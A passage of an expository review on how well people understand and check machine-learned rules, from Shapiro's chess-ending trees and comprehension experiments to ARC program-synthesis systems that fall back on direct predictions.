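Early work on chess endings showed that a rule can be explicit and accurate and still be hard for experts to understand. A program called ID3 learned decision trees that classified positions, but the trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them, according to Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. Rules written by people could be unreadable too. In 1977 Don Beal produced 48 rules that correctly separated wins from draws in the ending of king and pawn against king. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, calls them "completely opaque to human inspection".

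Shapiro wanted rules that a person could understand and also check by applying them mentally to any position. The method, structured induction, works like this:

1. A chess expert divides the problem into smaller problems, and divides those again if necessary.
2. For each small problem, the expert suggests a few questions about the position and supplies examples with the right answers.
3. A computer learns a small decision tree from the examples.
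4. The finished tree becomes a single question in the tree above it.

No tree could use more than seven questions, and the code behind each question was supposed to fit on one screen. Shapiro tried this on an ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and it is White's turn. The computer had to decide whether White could win. Put into words, the top tree looks like this, with the number of positions that each line settles:

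```
If White can safely capture the rook:              won      21,391
Else if Black can usefully delay the promotion:    not won  43,663
Else if Black controls the promotion square:       not won  36,081
Else if White is in stalemate:                     not won      48
Else if Black threatens a delayed skewer:          not won     101
Else:                                              won     108,434
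```

In a skewer, the rook attacks the king, which has to move and expose the new queen behind it. The second and last questions each stand for another tree. The whole rule had nine trees with 108 nodes and was eventually correct for all 209,718 positions.

The first version of the rule took four person-weeks and was wrong about 1,918 positions, or 0.9%. Danny Kopec, a chess master, then supplied positions intended to break it, which exposed 23 bugs. After another six person-weeks, 15 wrong positions remained. The team found these only when they could compare the rule with a complete table of the ending. They then fixed all 15 in under two hours, because the program could print the reasons for each answer.

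In this project, people found most of the known faults by testing and used the readable form to repair them quickly. Reading may also have helped them choose good tests, since Shapiro kept the trees simple partly so that experts could inspect them and think of counterexamples. But nobody tried to find the same faults by reading alone.

Shapiro does describe one fault that the table could not have revealed. The experts had suggested a question about whether White was in checkmate, but the computer left it out because other questions already gave the right answer for those positions. The program therefore classified two checkmates correctly for the wrong reasons. The experts were not worried at first because checkmate is rare in this ending. The fault mattered to Shapiro because the program was also supposed to explain its answers.

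ID3 could also learn perfectly accurate trees without the expert's subproblems, once the team had worked out which questions to ask. It needed 175 examples in one run, compared with 61 for the structured rule, but its trees took about 15% less computation to run than the structured ones. Shapiro rated the structured trees as far easier to understand, but did not base this on tests with readers.

Companies used the method on a much larger scale. Muggleton and Michie describe a Siemens system with 30,000 rules that took nine person-years to build. They also point out that researchers had done little to measure understanding. Statlog, a European project in the early 1990s, ran about 400 experiments to compare learning methods on industrial data but did not try to measure whether people could understand the results.

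### Whether people can apply a rule they have read

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) measure understanding much as a school comprehension test does. They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly. The title refers to a standard Michie set in 1988, which a learning program meets if people who study what it has learned do better than people who study only the examples.

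Their first experiment had 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The students read four short programs about family relationships and answered seven questions on each. In Prolog, a program is a list of rules like these, shown here in English:

```
X is a p of Y if X is the father of Y
X is a p of Y if X is the mother of Y
X is a p of Y if X is the father of Z, and Z is a p of Y
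X is a p of Y if X is the mother of Z, and Z is a p of Y
```

This program defines p, which means "ancestor". It has four rules, but the last two refer back to p, and students found it the hardest. They averaged about 4.2 correct answers out of seven, and 32 of the 78 could say what p meant. On a program for great-grandparents, which had eight rules in its longer version, they averaged about 6.2, and 54 understood what it meant. This suggests that length alone doesn't predict difficulty well. However, everyone read the ancestor program last, so tiredness may explain part of the gap.

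Familiar names also made the programs easier to understand. Some students saw "father" and "mother", while others saw the meaningless names q1 and q2, much as in Wentworth's relabelled diagram. Students who worked out what a program meant answered more questions correctly, but asking students to name the program before they answered didn't help. Finding the right name may therefore have been a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it.

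In the second experiment, 43 students saw a made-up chemistry problem whose hidden rule had the same structure as "is a grandparent of". Of these, 22 first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of seven on questions about new cases. After reading the rules that a learning system called Metagol had found, they averaged 5.24. The remaining 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

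This large effect is good evidence that people can use a rule they could not have discovered. But every rule in the experiment was correct, so a student could have got full marks by trusting the rules completely and following them carefully. The scores therefore don't show whether these students would have noticed a wrong rule.

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) tests which features of a rule slow readers down. It studies decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. The researchers varied the size of the rules and whether a repeated combination of conditions was written out every time or given a name that was then used in its place. They expected names to save readers time, as a programmer might.

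An earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found the opposite. Readers consistently took longer when the rules introduced new named concepts. Extra lines slowed them most, while repeating the same facts more often had a smaller effect. People also liked complicated rules less. However, accuracy changed much less than speed, so readers seem to have coped with harder rules mainly by taking more time.

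The result about names seems to conflict with Shapiro's method, which relies on naming each subproblem. The difference is probably that a chess master already knows what a skewer is, whereas a reader has to learn a newly invented concept before it saves any effort. Muggleton and colleagues also found that an extra named concept didn't help in general, though there was weak evidence that it helped with the great-grandparent program, where it shortened the text most. Having to learn new concepts is a problem for machine-written rules, which may use concepts that people have never needed.

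Findings from readers who set their own pace may be too optimistic about reviewers who are short of time. A reviewer with 20 minutes to check a long program can't spend an hour on it to stay as accurate.

### When a correct rule makes people worse

Reading a correct rule can even do harm. Ai and colleagues tested this with noughts and crosses, but most people already know the game, and three early trials showed no consistent effect, so they disguised it as the Island Game. The board has three islands of three territories each, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets match the lines in noughts and crosses, but players can't easily see the connection.

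A learning system called MIPlain produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. They use the idea of a pair, which means two of the three territories needed for a win when the third is still free. In words, the rules are roughly:

- To win in one move, complete a winning set.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
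- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that still allows you to reach the two-pair position next.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online who scored neither very high nor very low on a first test. They answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards, five for each length of win. During training, everyone chose between pairs of moves and saw which was correct. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules.

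| Wins in | Effect of seeing the explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | No significant difference |
| Two moves | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Worse, after an equal start (p = 0.005) |

The p-values are the chances of seeing differences at least this large if the explanations had no effect. They don't show how large the differences were.

The researchers explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation has to satisfy two limits to be helpful. The first concerns how much a person has to learn. Suppose a group of people can take in at most n rules. Learning them means picking the right ones from a number of possible programs, which the researchers estimate as

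B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts available, and j is the largest number of conditions in one rule. If a program comes from a larger set of possibilities than B, the researchers predict that explaining it will do harm.

For the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2. The researchers estimated that the people recruited online could manage two rules (n = 2), which makes B about 1,000, and that a group of students could manage four (n = 4), which makes B about a million. The full strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules, and the same formula gives about 34 billion possibilities. The researchers think people learned only part of this strategy and so chose worse moves than they would have found on their own.

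The second limit is the effort of using a rule. The researchers estimate this by adding up the symbols a person has to handle. Representing a nine-cell board counts as 10 units, for example, and working out a single move counts as 34. An explanation brings no benefit if applying the rule takes as much effort as solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. The rule for winning in one move doesn't help, because it amounts to looking for a winning move, which players would do anyway. The rule for winning in two moves saves effort, because players can count pairs instead of imagining every reply.

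The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence that the window explains it. The window fits the results, but the researchers estimated n from written answers that participants gave in the same study, so it needs a test on new people and new rules. The student group was also too small to support strong conclusions, with seven people who saw explanations and two who didn't.

If the first limit is right, people might manage a hard rule if they learn its parts first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this on people with no programming background, who had to arrange fruit by weight using only a balance scale. Some learned to merge two ordered rows into one before learning to sort a jumbled row, while others learned to sort first.

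People who learned merging first became better at sorting. Some rediscovered divide and conquer, the strategy of sorting small groups and then combining them. Explanations based on machine-learned rules also helped people adapt their strategies and perform better. This supports Shapiro's practice of building a large rule from small ones. However, the researchers knew in advance which smaller skill would be useful, while someone reviewing an unfamiliar program may not know which part to study first.

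### Whether people notice large mistakes

The best evidence on catching errors comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model multiplied numbers such as floor area by fixed weights and added the results.

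In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight facts and either showed or hid its weights. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the models gave identical rounded predictions, so any differences between the four groups with a model had to come from how the researchers presented it.

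After ten practice apartments, participants judged 12 new ones. For each, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments unusually had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who noticed the error should have given a lower estimate than the model. The experiment therefore tested separately how well the same people could predict the model's output and catch its errors.

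People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing its predictions. But they were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, even though its estimates were more accurate than their own. On the odd apartments, they were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who couldn't see the weights. The researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the American average and got much the same results.

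The researchers conclude that people who saw the weights probably did worse because the extra information distracted them from the apartment itself. In one of the other two experiments, people estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some people saw a note that pointed out the apartment's unusual layout. People who saw the weights again did worse without the note, but the difference almost disappeared with it. When the researchers looked back at the first two experiments, they found that people who had seen all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

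Other fields could probably use both remedies. A doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing the computer's, and a hospital could flag patients with unusual combinations of symptoms. The warning note worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were odd, but a hospital could flag only the combinations that someone had thought to look for.

The result is strong evidence that a readable model doesn't automatically make people better at catching mistakes. But the participants were members of the public judging one apartment after another, whereas the doctors in the pneumonia study judged the asthma rule itself.

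The apartment experiments suggest that displaying a rule can make it harder for people to supervise its answers. They don't show that experts are bad at checking a rule before anyone uses it, which is a different task. The doctors checked the asthma rule in advance, but that is only one case.

Hiding how a system works can cause problems too. Shapiro describes a Dutch steel mill whose output fell sharply in 1975, after the owners installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month investigation concluded that the operators didn't fully understand the control programs. They stood back until something was obviously wrong and then intervened too late, and the mill became less productive than mills with traditional controls. This suggests that supervisors need to understand something about a system, but nobody compared these operators with others who had a clearer display.

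### Reviewing programs that machines write

Programmers who review code from a language model usually check it before anyone relies on it, so their task is closer to the doctors' than to the apartment buyers'. None of these experiments tested that task. The participants read logic programs, sets of rules, game strategies or a list of weights, all short enough to fit on a screen, whereas the xv6 kernel has thousands of lines. We can't use a limit of two or four rules for people learning a game in under an hour to estimate how many lines a professional can review.

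Unlike these participants, professional programmers know the language, can return to a difficult passage, and can run the code on their own inputs. But they also face difficulties that the experiments left out, such as misleading comments and variable names. Another AI system could point out suspicious lines, as the note about unusual apartments did, but it might also draw attention away from the real fault.

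A decisive experiment would have to include wrong rules and ask people to find them. Researchers could collect puzzle programs that fit every example, of which some are right and some are false positives, and randomly assign reviewers to see one of these:

- only the puzzle and the proposed answer
- the answer and the program
- the answer and the program, with the means to run it on new inputs
- the answer and the program, with comments from an AI reviewer
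- the answer and a written explanation, but no program

Every group would judge the same answers, as in the apartment experiments, so that any difference came from what the reviewers saw. Another group would solve the puzzles without help, because a reviewer who can easily solve a puzzle can spot a wrong answer without reading the program. The researchers would repeat the comparison with programs of 10, 100 and 1,000 lines, and with both experts and ordinary users, to find out when reviewers start to miss more faults.

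They would also have to count how often reviewers reject correct programs, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. In the ARC results from Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, accuracy was at most 64% when a program fit the examples and 77% for direct predictions. Suppose reviewers read 100 fitting programs, 64 right and 36 wrong, and mistakenly reject 10% of the right ones. They would accept about 58 right programs. To match the accuracy of direct predictions, they could accept at most 17 wrong ones, so they would have to catch at least 19 of the 36.

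Reviewers would therefore need to catch just over half of the wrong programs to make the accepted ones as reliable as unreviewed direct predictions. Rejecting those programs would leave about a quarter of the tasks without an answer. People can also review direct predictions, so the programs would have a clear advantage only if reading them exposed more errors than looking at the answers alone.

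## Systems that use a rule where they find one and predict otherwise

When reviewers reject a wrong program, the task has no answer, and a system could then predict one directly. Researchers have combined programs and direct predictions in several ways, and the combinations often solve more tasks than either method alone. However, some of the extra answers come without a rule that people can check.

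### Searching first and predicting if the search fails

Li and colleagues built the simplest combination, which uses the direct predictor only when the program search fails:

1. The system runs the program search and keeps the programs that fit the worked pairs.
2. If there are any, it runs them on the new input and answers with one of their outputs.
3. If there are none, the direct predictor supplies the answer.

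Let F be the collection of outputs f(x_test) from the programs that fit. Then

y_test = a random choice from F, if F is not empty;
y_test = the y that maximises t(y | x_train, y_train, x_test), if F is empty.

In the larger experiments, the program search used the two most common outputs as its two attempts.

### How many answers come with a program

The combination solved 227 of the 400 public puzzles (56.75%), while programs alone solved 152. At least 75 of the correct answers, about a third, therefore came without a correct program, so people had no rule to read, run or test for those puzzles.

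This share depends heavily on how the system divides its computing time. The table shows the calculated share for four versions that Li and colleagues tested on the same 400 puzzles.

| Version | Programs alone | Combined | Correct answers without a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 training puzzles, no test-time training | 122 | 150 | At least 28 (19%) |
| The same, with test-time training | 122 | 173 | At least 51 (29%) |
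| About 400,000 training puzzles, with both aids | 152 | 227 | At least 75 (33%) |
| Small version for the competition | 56 | 146 | At least 90 (62%) |

Test-time training improved only the direct predictor, so the 23 additional puzzles it helped solve all came without a program. The small version searched far fewer programs, and most of its correct answers came without one. A company that cut its search budget to save money could also find that most of its system's correct answers have no program to check.

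Some programs don't contain a real rule. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025), a case study on ARC, describes programs that measured a simple property of a grid, such as its dimensions, and returned an output copied from the examples. The researchers could catch these by checking whether a program's output already appeared in its code. Anyone who counts how many answers come with a rule needs a similar check.

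The fallback handles only the puzzles for which the search found no rule. People therefore can't judge its reliability from how well the system does on other puzzles, and have to measure it separately.

### When a wrong program blocks a right prediction

A false positive stops this system from using the direct predictor, even if the prediction would have been right. This probably did little harm in Li and colleagues' system, since only about 9% of the programs that fit the examples were false positives.

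Using direct answers only when no program fit the examples would have helped little with the newer model that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested. Direct answers solved 28 tasks that DSL programs didn't, but for 27 of them a wrong program fit every example, so the fallback would have solved only one more. All the DSL methods together solved 72 tasks, so the combination could have solved at most 73, compared with 93 for direct answers alone. Preferring any program that fits is a bad policy when a network easily writes programs that fit the examples but often gets the rule wrong.

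Another option is to let a language model judge the candidates. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that produces up to 29 candidate answers for each test grid. Eight come from reasoning about the puzzle as text, 10 from pictures of it and 11 from code. Three judges, all copies of GPT-5.2, read the reasoning behind every candidate, and they don't automatically favor a program that fits the puzzle's examples. In one puzzle, 12 candidates were the same wrong grid and eight were another wrong grid, but the judges picked the only correct candidate.

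On the public tasks, the system produced all 29 candidates for 130 test grids. At least one candidate was right for 108 of these, but no program was right for 13 of the 108 (12%). Li and colleagues' system left a third without a correct program, though the tasks and models were different, and the judges here did not always choose a correct candidate. The judges could also combine parts of several candidates into a new grid, which solved one more test grid for which all 29 candidates had been wrong. Nobody could have checked that answer by reading the programs, because none of them produced it.

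### Deciding in advance which cases get a rule

With a program search, nobody knows beforehand which puzzles will get a rule. People who work with tables of data can settle this in advance by using a hybrid model, which has a readable part and an opaque part:

h(x) = the readable part's answer, if x is in Ω;
h(x) = the opaque part's answer, otherwise.

Here Ω is the set of cases the readable part covers. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), these are the cases that match at least one rule, and an opaque model decides the rest. Rudin's list for predicting arrests would become a hybrid model if its last line changed from "predict no arrest" to "use the network's prediction". Anyone could then see from the first three lines which defendants the rules cover.

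In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023), Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji define a model's transparency as the share of cases that go to the readable part. The designer can choose this share. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) combines accuracy, simplicity and transparency into one score, with weights the designer chooses. Ferry and colleagues extended CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's list, to find the best rule list that meets a minimum transparency set by the designer.

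In the experiments, the hybrid models were about as accurate as the opaque model alone, and sometimes more accurate. Simple rules can help because they are less likely to fit chance patterns in the cases they cover. The approach suits hospitals or courts, where one rule can apply to thousands of people, but not ARC, where every puzzle needs its own rule.

### Using predictions to find a program

Predictions can also help a search without supplying the final answer. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning*, built a system called TIIPS that builds programs one operation at a time. Suppose it gets these worked pairs:

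```
3, 1, 2  ->  2, 4, 6
5, 4     ->  8, 10
```

In this example, the program has to sort each list and then double every number. A network that writes the program by aiming only for the final output may not find a good first operation. A second network can predict the lists after one step, here [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5], and the first network then looks for an operation that produces them. The computer runs the chosen operation, and the search continues from the actual result. A bad prediction can misdirect a step, but the predicted values never become part of the program.

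TIIPS first searches for a program without using predictions. If that fails, it starts again with a prediction for the first step, then for the first two, and so on. After the guided steps, the program writer works towards the final output without predictions. ExeDec, an older system, uses a prediction at every step, so the program writer never chooses the steps itself.

The researchers tested all three approaches on tasks that combined familiar operations in new ways. All three used the same program-writing network and had the same number of attempts.

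| Tasks | No predictions | Predictions at every step | TIIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 6.3% | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| Lists | 12.0% | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| Lists with more complex operations | 16.8% | 23.3% | 29.8% |

On the simpler list tasks, TIIPS solved an average of 221 that neither of the other two approaches solved, while they solved only about one that TIIPS missed. Choosing the better of their finished answers could not have solved the tasks that only TIIPS solved.

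Every answer from TIIPS comes with a program, so it avoids the fallback's main drawback. But it found no correct program for most of the list tasks. The study did not include a purely direct predictor, so it doesn't show how many of those tasks a fallback would have solved.

### Programs with neural networks inside

Li and colleagues suggest going further and writing programs whose basic operations are themselves neural networks. A program could leave a perceptual judgement to a network and do the rest in ordinary code:

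```python
def solve(grid):
    for shape in find_shapes(grid):
        if looks_horizontal(shape):   # a neural network decides
            recolour(grid, shape, 8)
    return grid
```

If the other two functions are ordinary code, a reader can see that the program considers one shape at a time and that the only change it can make to a shape is to turn it light blue. People could prove that it never changes the background, whatever the network outputs. But they can't tell from the code why a ragged shape counts as horizontal, because `looks_horizontal` is a network, so they have to test it on many shapes instead.

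Small errors in such a network can add up. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that rules combine reliably only if each computes exactly what it specifies, and that combining approximations makes the result worse. If the network judges 95% of shapes correctly and its errors are independent, it will get every shape right in only 36% of grids with 20 shapes.

### Rules written in English

In 2025 Jeremy Berman replaced the Python programs in his ARC system with English instructions because many ARC-AGI-2 rules would have needed long, fragile code, as he explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. In the new system, the language model Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of the model apply each set to the inputs of the worked examples, and the system scores the resulting grids. If no set gets every example right, Grok-4 revises the best five. If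 that also fails, it combines the best sets into five new ones.

The system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports a score of 26.6% from its own run of the system on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Combining the system with another solver, which scored 24.4% alone, raised the score to 30.8%.

English instructions are easy to read, but a reader can't be sure from them what the model will do. For example, "turn every yellow plus light blue" doesn't specify what to do with a plus inside a solid yellow square, so one run of the model might recolour it and another might leave it alone. The Python function for this puzzle determines what happens in that case.

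This also weakens the test against the examples. The model may produce a wrong grid because the instruction is wrong or because it carried the instruction out badly. It may also produce a right grid by filling a gap in the instruction with a sensible guess, which it might not repeat on the new input. Berman has more than 100,000 records of models writing obviously false instructions, for instance after confidently deciding a lopsided object was symmetrical.

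The system built by Imbue (2026), an AI company, prompts a language model to describe the rule in English before writing it in Python. The computer runs only the Python, so people can find out what the system will do by running the program, even if the English description is wrong.

### When writing a rule is optional

A strong model may not write a rule if it can manage without one. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) tested this in *Tycho* on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Their system lets a language model build a Python model of a game, check it against the moves so far and use it to plan. The language model can also choose its next move without building one.

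In 12 runs through all the games, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for help with building a Python model only once, although they did write some search code of their own. They still completed nearly every game. In other runs, the software automatically repaired the Python model whenever it failed a check. In those runs, 42% of Fable's moves and 65% of Opus's matched a plan from the Python model, although a match doesn't prove that the plan caused the move. These runs needed fewer moves but cost about three times as much in computing. People who want readable rules from strong models may therefore have to require them and accept higher computing costs.

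An accurate rule also did not guarantee good play. In an earlier run with Claude Opus 4.8, the system built a Python model that repeatedly reproduced how the pieces moved in one game, but the system misjudged the goal and made 314 moves without finishing a level.

### What to do when there is no rule

An organisation that uses a combined system must decide what to do when the search finds no program. It can give the direct prediction with a warning that nobody can explain it, pass the case to a person, or give no answer.

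If the search in Li and colleagues' study found fitting programs only for the 152 puzzles it solved, 248 of the 400 puzzles were left without a rule. Direct prediction solved 75 of those. People would solve roughly 149 of them if they scored 60.2%, the average person's score on all 400.

| Policy for the 248 puzzles | Right, out of 400 | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a label | 227 | 173 | 0 |
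| Pass to a person | About 301 | About 99 | 0 |
| Give no answer | 152 | 0 | 248 |

In practice, false positives would add some wrong answers under every policy. People might also score below 60.2% on these puzzles, which could be harder than average.

*Labelling* does not reduce the number of tasks solved, but only 30% of the labelled answers are right. Without the label, a user would know only that the system is right 57% of the time overall, and would trust these answers far too much.

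*Passing cases to a person* solves the most puzzles, but someone has to work on 248 of them. Land lists the cost of a human panel on ARC-AGI-2 as $17 per task. At that rate, the 248 puzzles would cost about $4,200.

*Giving no answer* loses 75 correct answers and avoids 173 wrong ones. Answering is better only if the benefit of a right answer is more than 2.3 times the harm of a wrong one. A system can also give a partial answer, as Tycho's Python models do when they leave unknown cells blank. But withholding an answer can be dangerous when someone needs an instruction immediately, as the airliner's crew did over Washington.

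Agreement between different methods may also help people decide which cases to review. Land's system stopped early on 37 test grids because its first eight candidates, from text and code, largely agreed. It got 36 of them right, compared with 92 of the 130 that needed all 29 candidates. The grids where it stopped early were probably easier, but knowing which ones are easier helps a reviewer with limited time. On the one it got wrong, every candidate applied a colour key as in the examples, but the new puzzle reversed it.
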